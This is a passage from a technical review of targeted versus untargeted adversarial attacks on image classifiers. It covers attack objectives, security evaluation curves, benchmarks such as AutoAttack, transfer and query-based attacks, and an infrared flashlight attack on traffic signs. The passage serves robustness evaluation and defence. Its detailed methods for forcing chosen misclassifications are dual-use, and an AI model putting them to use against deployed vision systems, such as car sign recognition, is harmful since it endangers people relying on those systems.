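| 4 | (0.80, 1.60) | 2.20 | 1.80 | 1.60 | −0.60 | cup |
| 5 | (1.20, 2.00) | 1.80 | 2.20 | 2.00 | −0.20 | plate |
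| 6 | (0.79, 2.37) | 2.21 | 1.79 | 2.37 | 0.16 | detergent |
| 7 | (0.99, 2.30) | 2.01 | 1.99 | 2.30 | 0.28 | detergent |
| 8 | (1.14, 2.22) | 1.86 | 2.14 | 2.22 | 0.08 | detergent |

From step 3 onwards, the path zigzags across the line x1 = 1 as it climbs. At step 6 it reaches the edge of the budget, and the projection acts on every later step in the table. The best permitted point is (1, √5.25), or about (1, 2.29), where cup and plate both score 2 and Ω ≈ 0.29.

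The second term of Ω is essential here. An attacker who ignored the competing classes and only raised detergent's score would move straight up to (0, 2.5). Detergent would score 2.5 there, its highest score within the budget, but cup would still score 3, so the robot would still answer cup.

### What can go wrong in the search

In the table, step 7 comes very close to the best point, but step 8 overshoots it and Ω falls from 0.28 to 0.08. With a fixed step size, the algorithm can keep jumping across the line where cup and plate have equal scores. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count the fixed step among the main weaknesses of PGD. Their version starts with large steps and stores the best image found so far. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and restarts from that image.

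An error-generic attack can also fail by moving towards a wrong class that it cannot reach within the budget. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input value and three classes. Increasing the value brings one wrong class closer to the true class without overtaking it within the budget, while decreasing the value lets the other wrong class overtake it. An attack that starts at a random point moves towards whichever wrong class has the higher score there, so half the time it goes the wrong way and gets stuck at the edge of the budget. With two random starts, it succeeds 75% of the time.

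Gowal and colleagues then repeated this test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an error was possible, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. This rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes could be reached. Trying every target always finds the error in this linear setting. Melis and colleagues' algorithm always starts from the original image, so it makes only one attempt.

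The error-specific problem does not have this weakness when the scores are linear. Its Ω is then the smallest of several linear functions, one for each competing class, so an attacker maximising it cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The error-generic attacker minimises the same kind of function, which can have several local minima, one for each wrong class. For linear scores, the error-specific goal is therefore easier to search for, even though it is harder to satisfy. With deep networks, either attacker can get stuck, because the scores are not linear in the pixels.

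### Margin or cross-entropy

Many attacks replace the margin with cross-entropy, the function that most image classifiers minimise during training. It first turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_l exp(f_l)

The error-generic attacker maximises −log p_y, which makes the true class y less probable. The error-specific attacker maximises log p_t, which makes the target t more probable. Adding the two objectives gives log p_t − log p_y = f_t − f_y, because the sums in the denominators cancel. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that, when t is the strongest wrong class, this is the margin that an error-generic attacker tries to increase.

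The main difference is that every class contributes to the cross-entropy gradient in proportion to its probability. In the worked example, the starting probabilities are 84% for cup, 11% for plate and 4% for detergent. The error-generic cross-entropy gradient is about (0.27, 0.04), so it points mainly towards plate and slightly towards detergent. The error-specific gradient starts at about (0.73, 0.96) and turns gradually as plate becomes more probable. On the line x1 = 1, the error-specific gradient points straight up, whereas the margin's gradient would flip from one diagonal to the other. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) proves that the margin is a limiting case of cross-entropy. As the scores are divided by a smaller and smaller number before they become probabilities, the weight of the wrong classes shifts entirely to the strongest competitor,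 and the gradient's direction approaches that of the margin.

Cross-entropy gives the optimiser a smoother path, but it maximises the target's probability, which does not always make the target the robot's answer. In the worked example with a budget of 2.3, detergent's probability peaks at 37%, at about (0.68, 2.20), but cup's probability there is 41%, so the robot still answers cup. The margin is highest at about (1, 2.07), where detergent's probability is only 35% but cup and plate are each below 33%, so the robot answers detergent.

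Cross-entropy also works badly on a very confident model. Multiplying every score in the example by 20 would leave all the robot's answers unchanged, but cup's initial probability would differ from 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The gradient would be almost zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found a defended model whose gradient had been rounded to zero for nearly every pixel value, which made PGD with cross-entropy ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work much better without changing any of the model's answers. The margin's gradient does not vanish in this way, but it scales with the scores, which affects the size of each step. Biggio and colleagues avoided that problem in 2013 by rescaling every gradient to length 1.

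In experiments on error-generic attacks, the margin usually works better than cross-entropy. Xie and colleagues ran PGD with each objective on 29 of the most robust image classifiers and measured how many images each model still classified correctly. Accuracy was lower with the margin on 26 of the 29. The gap was often about two percentage points, but on one ImageNet model the margin reduced accuracy to 59.8% and cross-entropy only to 67.6%. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) compared the two on 25 defended models. The margin was stronger on 22, tied on one and weaker on two. Using cross-entropy for the first half of the steps and the margin for the second half beat either objective alone on all 25, so a model that withstands an attack with one objective may still fail against an attack that uses another or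 combines them.

The evidence on error-specific attacks is less consistent. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for reaching a chosen class with the smallest possible change. On pictures of handwritten digits, both the margin and cross-entropy always reached the target, but for an average target class the change was about 25% larger with cross-entropy. They explain that the gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original image and becomes very large on the way to the target, so no fixed balance between reaching the target and keeping the change small suits the whole search. That explanation applies less to an attack with a fixed budget, which doesn't have to balance the two. *Square Attack* (2019), a black-box method that tries random changes without using a gradient, uses the margin for error-generic attacks but cross-entropy for error-specific ones. The stated reason is that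 a target has to gain on all the other classes, and cross-entropy takes all of them into account.

A third option is to compute the margin from the probabilities instead of the scores. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, this version found an adversarial example for only 44% of the images, while the margin of the scores found one for every image. Yet Xie and colleagues found it the strongest objective on all 29 of their models, by between 0.03 and 1.56 percentage points. The results probably differ because Carlini and Wagner attacked undefended models, whose probabilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. Xie and colleagues attacked models trained to resist attacks, and used only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient still produced a full step.

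Most of these comparisons limit the ℓ∞ distance, but the iCub attack mostly limits the ℓ2 distance. When Croce and Hein repeated their comparison on models trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, the choice of objective made very little difference. A more practical advantage of the margin for the iCub is that it works directly on the last stage's scores, which are not probabilities.

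## How success is measured

The comparisons of objectives measured either accuracy at a fixed budget or the size of the smallest change that reaches the target. Neither of these is the rate at which an error-specific attacker with a fixed budget makes the system predict the class they wanted.

### The smallest change or the most confident error

In its error-generic form, a minimum-perturbation attack solves this problem:

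minimise d(x, x′)
subject to c*(x′) ≠ y
and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

The error-specific form replaces the first condition with c*(x′) = t. Maximum-confidence attacks, which Melis and colleagues ran on the iCub, instead limit the distance and optimise the margin Ω.

In the worked example with cup, plate and detergent, the smallest error-generic change left plate barely ahead of cup, while the maximum-confidence attack made a change twice as large and put plate ahead by 2. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attack software, describes this as a trade-off, since a more confident error generally needs a larger change.

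A minimum-perturbation attack produces a distance for each image, and papers usually report the mean or median. A maximum-confidence attack produces a right or wrong answer for each image at each perturbation budget, so the natural summary is a percentage.

### Security evaluation curves

A security evaluation curve plots a recogniser's accuracy against the attack budget, d_max. To draw one, a tester attacks every image in a test set with a given budget, records the share that the recogniser still classifies correctly, and repeats this for larger budgets. The idea comes from the 2014 framework of Biggio and colleagues. They argued that designers should simulate attacks before putting a system into use, because ordinary testing assumes future inputs will resemble the data collected during design, and an attacker deliberately breaks that assumption.

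At a budget of zero, the curve shows the ordinary accuracy. A steep fall after that means small changes cause many errors. Biggio and Roli illustrate the use of such curves with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate without an attack but loses accuracy faster as the budget grows, so anyone choosing by ordinary accuracy alone would pick the more fragile classifier.

Curves can also cross at larger budgets, so a ranking at a single budget is unreliable. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 classifiers of small photographs at a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. (This is Luca Melis, not Marco Melis, who led the iCub study.) Rankings also depend on the choice of distance. One model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes came first under ℓ∞ but in the bottom half under ℓ0 (the number of changed values), ℓ1 and ℓ2.

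Carlini and colleagues use the curve of accuracy against attack budget to check whether the attack works. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, because every image allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. It should fall to zero with an unlimited budget, since the attacker could replace the picture with one of a different object. Changing every pixel value by at most half its range can turn any picture solid grey, so if a recogniser still beats random guessing at that ℓ∞ budget, the attack is faulty.

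### Does a security test need confident errors?

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A security test should show how badly a system can fail when an attacker may change the input up to some limit.
2. An attacker with that much freedom would use it to make the wrong answer as confident as possible, and has no reason to stop at the first error.
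3. Attacking at one limit after another gives a full curve, from which the tester can conclude that changes no larger than ε reduce performance by no more than δ.
4. Minimally perturbed examples support only a statement about the average change needed, which is not a worst-case bound.
5. Minimum-perturbation attacks therefore suit the study of how sensitive a model is, and maximum-confidence attacks suit security testing.

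The fourth premise is the weak one. It is true of the mean distance but not of the individual distances. If the smallest change that fools the recogniser on some image is 90, the recogniser withstands every budget below 90 on that image and fails at every larger one. Carlini and colleagues point out that a tester can sort the images by this distance and read off accuracy at every budget:

accuracy at budget d = share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than d

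Suppose the smallest changes that make the recogniser misclassify five images have distances of 0, 40, 90, 150 and 220, where 0 means that it was wrong from the start. Accuracy is 80% without an attack, 60% at a budget of 50 and 20% at a budget of 200. Five other images with distances of 0, 10, 10, 240 and 240 have the same mean, 100, but their accuracy is 40% at both budgets. This difference is visible in the sorted distances but not in the mean.

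Scionis and colleagues, who include Biggio and Roli, now build their curves this way. It can also save work, since ten points on a curve for 700 images take 7,000 runs of a fixed-budget attack but only 700 runs of a minimum-perturbation attack. A tester can also convert in the other direction, by searching for the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds on each image. Cinà and colleagues did this with Croce and Hein's adaptive-step-size attack, which then ranked among the best at finding small changes.

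The third premise is also too strong, whichever kind of attack produces the curve, because an attack can miss errors that exist. Scionis and colleagues note that the distance an attack finds is never smaller than the true minimum, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one. A better attack could reduce accuracy below the supposed worst case.

### What confidence still adds

An attacker who works from a substitute model has a good reason to go well past the boundary. Suppose the substitute's output changes from cup to plate at x1 = 1, as in the worked example, but the real robot's output changes at x1 = 1.2. The smallest change that fools the substitute stops just past 1, where the robot still outputs cup. The maximum-confidence example at x1 = 2 fools both. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) explains the advantage of high-confidence examples this way and adds that they need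 larger changes.

Carlini and Wagner used transfer to test defences. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and showed that these also fooled the distilled one.

Confidence can also help an attacker evade a detector. Melis and colleagues argue that a minimally altered image may sit just inside the region of a wrong class while its deep features are still far from those of any training image, so a rule that rejects unusual features can catch it. A larger perturbation budget lets the attacker move the features among those of real images of the wrong class. But a white-box tester who knows about the detector can count only errors that the detector accepts as successes, and measure the smallest change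 that produces one. Minimum distances are therefore enough to draw the curve for a fully known system. Confidence matters most when the attacker is unsure of the model, or when the image will change again before the robot sees it.

### Accuracy and the target hit rate

In an error-generic attack, every wrong answer is a success, so accuracy under attack measures what the attacker cares about. Papers that report a success rate instead should specify which images they count. Suppose a recogniser classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before an attack and only 20 of those 80 afterwards, and gets the other 20 wrong both times. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) counts only the images classified correctly before the attack, which gives a success rate of 60 out of 80, or 75%. Cinà and colleagues count all the images, which gives 80 out of 100, or 80%.

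Accuracy is not enough for an error-specific attack, because it also falls when the recogniser gives a wrong answer that the attacker did not want. In the worked example, the attack aimed at detergent passed through points where the robot answered plate. The missing figure is the target hit rate, the share of attacked images that receive exactly the target class. The following numbers are invented. They describe 100 images of detergent that an attacker wants the robot to call a cup:

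| Budget | Answer: detergent (true class) | Answer: cup (target class) | Answer: another wrong class | Accuracy | Target hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 90% | 1% |
| 50 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 10% |
| 100 | 25 | 35 | 40 | 25% | 35% |
| 200 | 5 | 85 | 10 | 5% | 85% |

The single hit at a budget of zero is an ordinary mistake. At a budget of 100, the robot misclassifies 75 images, but only 35 of them as the attacker's target. A reader who saw only the accuracy column could conclude that the attack works three times out of four. The hit rate can never exceed the error rate, so accuracy gives an upper limit on it. Melis and colleagues report accuracy for both attacks but no target hit rate, so their error-specific curves show only this limit.

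*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports results for error-generic and error-specific attacks separately, and gives both success-rate and accuracy curves. In other work, attacks called "targeted" are not always scored by how often they produce the target class. Scionis and colleagues aim some of their attacks at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, but count any resulting error as a success, so the target only guides the search and the goal is still error-generic.

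### Which target the attacker picks

An error-specific result also depends on how the tester chose the targets. Carlini and Wagner report three versions:

- **Average case:** the tester picks a wrong class at random.
- **Best case:** the tester attacks towards every wrong class and reports the easiest.
- **Worst case:** the tester attacks towards every wrong class and reports the hardest.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. For a hypothetical image from the seven-object set, the smallest changes needed to reach the six wrong classes might be 60, 80, 110, 150, 190 and 250. The best case is then 60, the average is 140 and the worst case is 250. With a budget of 100, the attacker succeeds in the best case, fails in the worst case, and succeeds one time in three with a random target. The recogniser and the budget are the same in all three cases, so a success rate means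 little unless the paper also reports how the targets were chosen.

In the best case, the attacker accepts whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, which amounts to an error-generic attack. Carlini and Wagner describe an ordinary error-generic attack as a quicker and often less accurate way to find the same result. They also warn that if a classifier is 80% accurate, the best case requires no change to the 20% of images it already gets wrong.

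Trying every target takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as targets, and a sample like this can miss both the easiest and the hardest targets. Melis and colleagues used a different target class in each repetition and averaged the results, so their error-specific figures are closest to the average case.

### How to count "unknown"

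Suppose that a recogniser with a reject option, which lets it answer "unknown", receives 100 altered images of detergent, again with cup as the target. In this invented case it answers detergent 15 times, cup 40 times, another wrong class 10 times and "unknown" 35 times:

| How the tester counts "unknown" | Accuracy | Target hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 50% | 40% |
| As wrong | 15% | 40% |
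| Not at all | 15 of 65, or 23% | 40 of 65, or 62% |

The choice more than triples the accuracy without changing any answers. The target hit rate stays the same if the tester divides by all 100 images.

Melis and colleagues count "unknown" as correct only for altered images. Under this rule, accuracy can rise at very small budgets, as it does for one of their classifiers. If a recogniser rejects ten unaltered images and still rejects them after an invisible change to each, ten mistakes become ten correct answers. The scoring rule alone could therefore produce a rising accuracy curve, which would normally suggest a faulty attack.

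Counting "unknown" as correct also means that a recogniser that rejects every image gets a perfect score under attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for accuracy on unaltered images as well, and suggest plotting how it falls as the rejection threshold becomes stricter.

### How much the attack software matters

All these figures depend on the program that runs the attack. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original code, on nine image classifiers. Each attack was limited to a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. The benchmark kept the best adversarial example an attack found, whereas many libraries return the last one, which may be worse.

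To score the attacks, Cinà and colleagues first combine them all. For each image they take the smallest successful change that any attack found, and these distances give the lowest curve the whole collection can produce. An attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes to that one:

score = (B − A) / (B − A*)

Cinà and colleagues call the score (B − A)/(B − A*) local optimality, and its average over several classifiers global optimality. A is the area under the attack's curve, and A* is the area under the combined curve. B is the area of a rectangle whose height is the accuracy without an attack and whose width is the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. If a classifier starts at 90% accuracy and the combined curve reaches zero at a budget of 200, B is 0.9 × 200 = 180. If A is 90 and A* is 60, the score is 90/120, or 75%.

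The same attack could score very differently from one library to another. The largest gaps they discuss involve APGD, the attack by Croce and Hein with the adaptive step size:

| Images and distance | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), ℓ1 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) | ART used five random starts instead of one |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) | AdvLib used a rescaled margin, the original cross-entropy |
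| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) | As above |

Extra random starts normally make an attack stronger, but in this test they used up the permitted runs before the attack could try smaller budgets. ART's low score is therefore partly due to the limit on runs. Other problems were programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

A weak implementation of an attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the benchmark by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, connects this problem with the European AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A model could pass a test that uses a weak attack and still be easy to fool with a better one.

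No single attack in the benchmark scored 100%, because different attacks did best on different images. If one attack fools the model on 50 of 100 images and a second fools it on 30 of the remaining 50, the model withstands both on only 20. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this combined result instead of a separate accuracy for each attack. The combined curve reflects only the attacks in the collection, so a score near 100% does not prove that an attack found the smallest possible changes. Cinà and colleagues ran every attack with an error-generic goal, so a high score in their ranking is not evidence of a high target hit rate.

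## Which of the two is harder to achieve

Every error-specific success is also an error-generic success, so at every budget the best possible error-generic attack succeeds on at least as many images as the best possible error-specific one. Write d_t(x) for the smallest change that makes the recogniser answer t. The smallest change that causes any error is then

d_generic(x) = min over t ≠ y of d_t(x)

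so an error-generic attacker only ever needs the change for the cheapest target.

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, measured how the cost rises for other targets. They ranked the classes by the score each gave the original image, with the true class first, and attacked towards the classes ranked second to fifth. The figures are average ℓ2 distances:

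| Attack and images | Any wrong class | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 0.161 | 0.211 | 0.242 | 0.268 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, ImageNet | 0.154 | 0.160 | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| Iterated gradient steps (BIM), CIFAR-10 | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.348 | 0.399 | 0.444 |
| One gradient step (FGSM), CIFAR-10 | 1.139 | 1.064 | 6.075 | 8.547 | 9.179 |

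In the last two rows, reaching the second-ranked class took slightly less change than causing any error. This could not happen if both attacks always found the smallest change that works and were tested on the same images. The attacks do not always find the smallest change, and Morimoto and colleagues averaged each attack only over the images on which it succeeded, so the columns may cover different images. The last row also shows that a single step in one direction is poorly suited to reaching a distant target.

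### Aiming at one class to cause any error

The inclusion argument is about the best possible attacks, whereas a real error-generic search can miss an error by moving towards a wrong class that is out of reach. Gowal and colleagues avoid this with an attack they call MultiTargeted, which tries the wrong classes one at a time:

1. List every class except the true one, or only the T highest-scoring wrong classes if there are too many.
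2. Take the next class t on the list and start from a random image within the budget.
3. Run projected gradient descent to increase f_t(x′) − f_y(x′), the target's score minus the true class's score.
4. Keep any image that the model misclassifies, whichever wrong class it gets.
5. Repeat from new random starts if the computation allows, then move on to the next class.

The objective in line 3 is simpler than the error-specific margin because it ignores all the other classes. In the worked example with cup, plate and detergent, an attacker who considered only cup and detergent ended up with an object classified as a plate, which is a success for MultiTargeted.

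In the earlier example with one input value, an ordinary attack with two random starts succeeded 75% of the time. In a harder version, only a small part of the permitted range leads towards the reachable class, and two random starts succeed 25% of the time, or about 13% for each start. MultiTargeted always succeeds in both versions because it runs once against each wrong class.

When the scores are linear, each difference f_t − f_y is also linear, so gradient steps within a convex budget reach its maximum from any starting point. The maximum of the error-generic objective is the largest of these maxima, and MultiTargeted finds it by computing all of them. The same holds for a deep network that is linear throughout the permitted region. Without this linearity, MultiTargeted is not guaranteed to find the maximum, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which the ordinary attack is more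 likely to succeed.

On real networks, MultiTargeted had only a small advantage over the ordinary attack. Both attacks had the same total number of gradient steps, for example 1,000 steps from each of 180 random starts for the ordinary attack, and 1,000 steps from each of 20 starts for each of nine targets for MultiTargeted. On two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, the ordinary attack reduced accuracy to 44.51% and 53.70%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05% and 53.07%. MultiTargeted with one start per target still beat the ordinary attack with hundreds of random starts. On a model for handwritten digits, the ordinary attack did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. That model is far from linear around its data, so extra starts helped more than extra objectives.

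A comparison of two ImageNet models shows why the difference can matter even when it is small. One was a standard network, and the other had extra layers meant to remove adversarial noise. The second looked more robust under the ordinary error-generic attack, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Earlier tests with random targets had also favoured the second model. Gowal and colleagues suggest that its extra layers leave fewer wrong classes that an attack can reach, which is when an ordinary attack most often pursues one it cannot reach. A defence can therefore make a chosen error harder to cause without making errors in general harder to cause.

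MultiTargeted still pursues an error-generic goal, so none of this makes a chosen error easier to cause than any error.

Standard tests have adopted the same idea. AutoAttack, the test suite that Croce and Hein built around their adaptive-step-size attack, has four parts. One is an error-generic gradient attack with cross-entropy, and another is Square Attack. The other two each run against nine target classes. As *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains, if one target fails, the attack tries another. One of these two attacks increases a rescaled difference of scores:

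(f_t − f_y) / (f_(1) − ½(f_(3) + f_(4)))

Here f_(1), f_(3) and f_(4) are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores, so the formula needs at least four classes. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so making a model more confident by scaling up its scores does not hide its gradient. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them it reduced accuracy by more than 10% below the published figure. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images per model and lists the same two targeted attacks among the suite's four parts.

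### Classes, targets and budgets

How much harder the error-specific goal is depends partly on the number of classes. If an attack produced wrong answers at random, it would hit a given target one time in six with the iCub's seven-object set, one time in 27 with its 28-object set, and one time in 999 on ImageNet. But a longer list of classes also contains more that resemble the true one. In Morimoto and colleagues' results for Carlini and Wagner's attack, forcing the fifth-ranked class on CIFAR-10 took 71% more change than causing any error, and fifth place there is halfway down a list of ten. On ImageNet, where fifth place is near the very top of a list of 1,000, it took only 31% more.

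Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, show the effect of the target and the budget in attacks on traffic signs. They shone an infrared flashlight at a sign through a transparent film printed with small squares. Infrared light is invisible to people, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as a colour shift, mainly in the red channel. The squares block the light, so the parts of the sign behind them keep their normal colour. The equipment costs less than 50 US dollars.

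The attacker chooses the positions of the squares by trial and error, using only the class probabilities that the classifier returns. Each query moves some squares at random, and the attacker keeps the new arrangement if it improves the margin between the classes. The number of squares moved shrinks as the search goes on. The search stops once the margin crosses zero. Zimmer and colleagues first simulated this on photographs of German and American signs. In dim light (10 lux), they obtained these success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets:

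| Goal | German signs | American signs |
|---|---|---|
| Any sign to any wrong sign | 95.1% (68) | 98.0% (72) |
| Speed limit to the highest speed limit | 99.9% (28) | 100% (31) |
| Speed limit to the lowest speed limit | 96.1% (128) | 100% (16) |
| Stop sign to a chosen speed limit | 76.4% (376) | 98.5% (91) |

Two of the error-specific goals have higher success rates than the error-generic one, but the tests used different images, so this does not contradict the inclusion argument. The error-generic test included all kinds of signs, while the two error-specific tests used only speed-limit signs, which look much alike. On the same speed-limit signs, causing any error would have been at least as easy as causing a specific one.

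Zimmer and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the stop sign to its dissimilarity from speed limit signs. Their results suggest that the choice of signs matters, although they write elsewhere that it has only a minor effect. In brighter light (2,000 lux), attempts to make the classifier read a German speed limit sign as 20 km/h succeeded for 99% of the 30 km/h and 70 km/h signs but for only 81% of the 60 km/h signs. Numerical closeness is evidently a poor guide to which signs the classifier confuses. When the attack started from a yield sign and targeted less similar signs, it succeeded at most 85% of the time and took about 500 queries.

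Daylight has much the same effect as a smaller perturbation budget, because the flashlight changes the image less in brighter surroundings. As the light increased from 10 to 4,000 lux, error-generic success on German signs fell from 95% to 68%, while success at getting a stop sign classified as a chosen speed limit fell from 76% to 15%. The gap grew from 19 to 53 percentage points. Success rates fell more slowly on the American signs, which Zimmer and colleagues attribute partly to the smaller number of classes.

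The gap between the two attacks must disappear at a budget of zero, where neither can change anything, and at very large budgets, where both can always succeed. Any claim that one goal is harder by a given number of points therefore applies only to a particular budget.

The attack also worked on real signs filmed from a car moving at 30 km/h. It achieved the three error-specific goals in 98%, 90% and 84.5% of video frames and the error-generic goal in 84.4%. Each figure comes from ten patterns for a single pair of signs, so these tests show that an attacker can cause a chosen error outdoors, but they are too limited to show which goal is harder.

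### Attacks through a substitute model

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the strictest black-box setting, in which the attacker prepares the altered image on a substitute model and sends no queries to the real one, so the attacker cannot test the image beforehand. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that such attacks are not guaranteed to succeed against the real model, however well they transfer on average.

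The worked example shows why a chosen label transfers less easily than an error of any kind. With a budget of 2.5, the best error-specific image gives detergent a score of 2.29, against 2 for both cup and plate. If the real robot's plate score is 0.5 higher than the substitute's, the robot answers plate, which is an error but not the chosen one. If the cup score is 0.5 higher instead, the robot answers cup and the attack fails completely. The error-generic image at the same budget gives plate 3.5 and cup 0.5, so it still causes an error in both cases. An error-specific attacker has to guess correctly how the target's score compares with every other class's in the real model, and usually has a smaller margin for error.

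In experiments the difference is large. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 16 levels out of 255. For most methods the substitute was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They tried the altered images on 13 models, including ResNet-50 itself and five defences. Several methods appear under both goals:

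| Method | Average success, any wrong class | Average success, target class |
|---|---|---|
| L2T, which learns how to transform the image at each step | 76.4% | 56.6% |
| DeCoWA, which warps the image | 74.4% | 23.8% |
| BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image | 74.0% | 23.6% |
| BFA, which disrupts the network's internal features | 71.6% | 4.3% |

The first three methods compute gradients on altered copies of the image, so that the attack depends less on peculiarities of the substitute. BSR's problem was clearly transfer to other networks. It hit the target on every image with ResNet-50, but on only 27% with another convolutional network, VGG-16, and 4% with a vision transformer (ViT), which has a quite different architecture. The corresponding rates for causing any error were 99%, 97% and 54%. BFA hit the target only 25% of the time even on the substitute.

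Error-specific attacks still rarely succeeded when the attacker used several substitute models at once. A basic attack on four convolutional networks together caused errors on 32% to 68% of images for four transformer-based models, but made them predict the attacker's chosen class on less than 1%.

These comparisons need some care, partly because the error-specific attacks had 300 steps and the error-generic ones only 10. The extra steps probably explain why L2T hit the target on 93.6% of images for one model, Visformer, but caused an error on only 88.0% in the error-generic test. In most other cases, the error-specific attacks succeeded less often despite the extra steps. Any error counts as a success under the formula that Wang and colleagues print, but they must have counted target hits in the error-specific tests. Many of those rates are close to zero, even for a defended model that made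 errors on about 40% of images under the weakest error-generic attacks.

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods designed for error-specific transfer generally do better at it than methods designed for error-generic transfer. Yet L2T, an error-generic method, had the highest average of all. M3D, the best of the error-specific methods, averaged 46.8%. It trains a generator to produce the changes while reducing disagreement between two substitute classifiers.

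The iCub should be an easier case than these benchmarks, because a substitute built on CaffeNet computes the same deep features as the robot.

Zimmer and colleagues also tested transfer, but only for the error-generic goal. Patterns computed on one sign classifier caused errors on a different one about 56% to 77% of the time, compared with more than 95% on the classifier used to compute them. They conclude that an attacker outdoors does not need to query the car's own classifier, but their experiments do not support that conclusion for the error-specific goal.

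### What queries cost

An attacker who can query the real model does not have to rely on transfer. If the model returns scores, the attacker can see whether a change has moved its output closer to the target class, as in the search for infrared patterns. In dim light, that search took an average of 16 to 376 queries for an error-specific attack, depending mostly on the signs.

*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports fewer queries for a method that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator. On small photographs in 100 classes, the error-generic attack on a ResNet-50 succeeded 97.79% of the time, with an average of 2.19 queries per image. The error-specific attack on a transformer, DeiT-Base, succeeded 64.05% of the time, with 60.26 queries. Because the two tests used different networks, the ratio of their results does not measure how much harder the error-specific attack is. Earlier methods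 did worse on the same error-specific test, with either success rates below 42% or many more queries.

If the model returns only a class name, the attacker cannot tell whether the target class is becoming more likely. HopSkipJump, an attack for this setting, starts from an image that already has the desired label and reduces its difference from the original. An error-generic attack can start from any misclassified image, but an error-specific attack needs an image of the target class. When Morimoto and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on ImageNet, the average ℓ2 distance from the original was 23.1 for any error, 40.0 when the target was the second-ranked class and 53.4 when it was the fifth.

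### When the attacked network has no labels

Many robots use a camera to locate themselves as well as to recognise objects. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot builds a map of its surroundings and tracks its position on it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked GCN-SLAM. Its neural network, GCNv2, picks out distinctive points in each camera frame. A second program matches these points between frames and calculates how the camera has moved.

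Gkeka and colleagues treated GCNv2 as a black box and used an ImageNet classifier, InceptionResNetV2, as the substitute. They computed changes that would make this classifier give a wrong label, added them to recorded indoor videos, and fed the altered frames to GCN-SLAM. They measured the average distance between the true and estimated positions, and the share of frames in which the system lost track of its position.

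The error-generic attack used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, GCN-SLAM lost track in 75.7% of the frames of one video, compared with none before the attack. In another video, the average position error rose from 16 to 63 centimetres at a budget of 0.10. A video of a desk was much less affected, probably because it showed many objects and had little camera movement.

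For the error-specific attack, they switched to projected gradient descent, since a single step is too weak to reach a chosen label. They also picked a new random target label for every frame. Giving all frames the same label made the attack less damaging. The order of the two attacks then depended on the budget:

- At a budget of 0.005, the error-specific attack produced position errors up to 30% larger than the error-generic one.
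- At budgets above 0.10, its position errors were smaller in every video.

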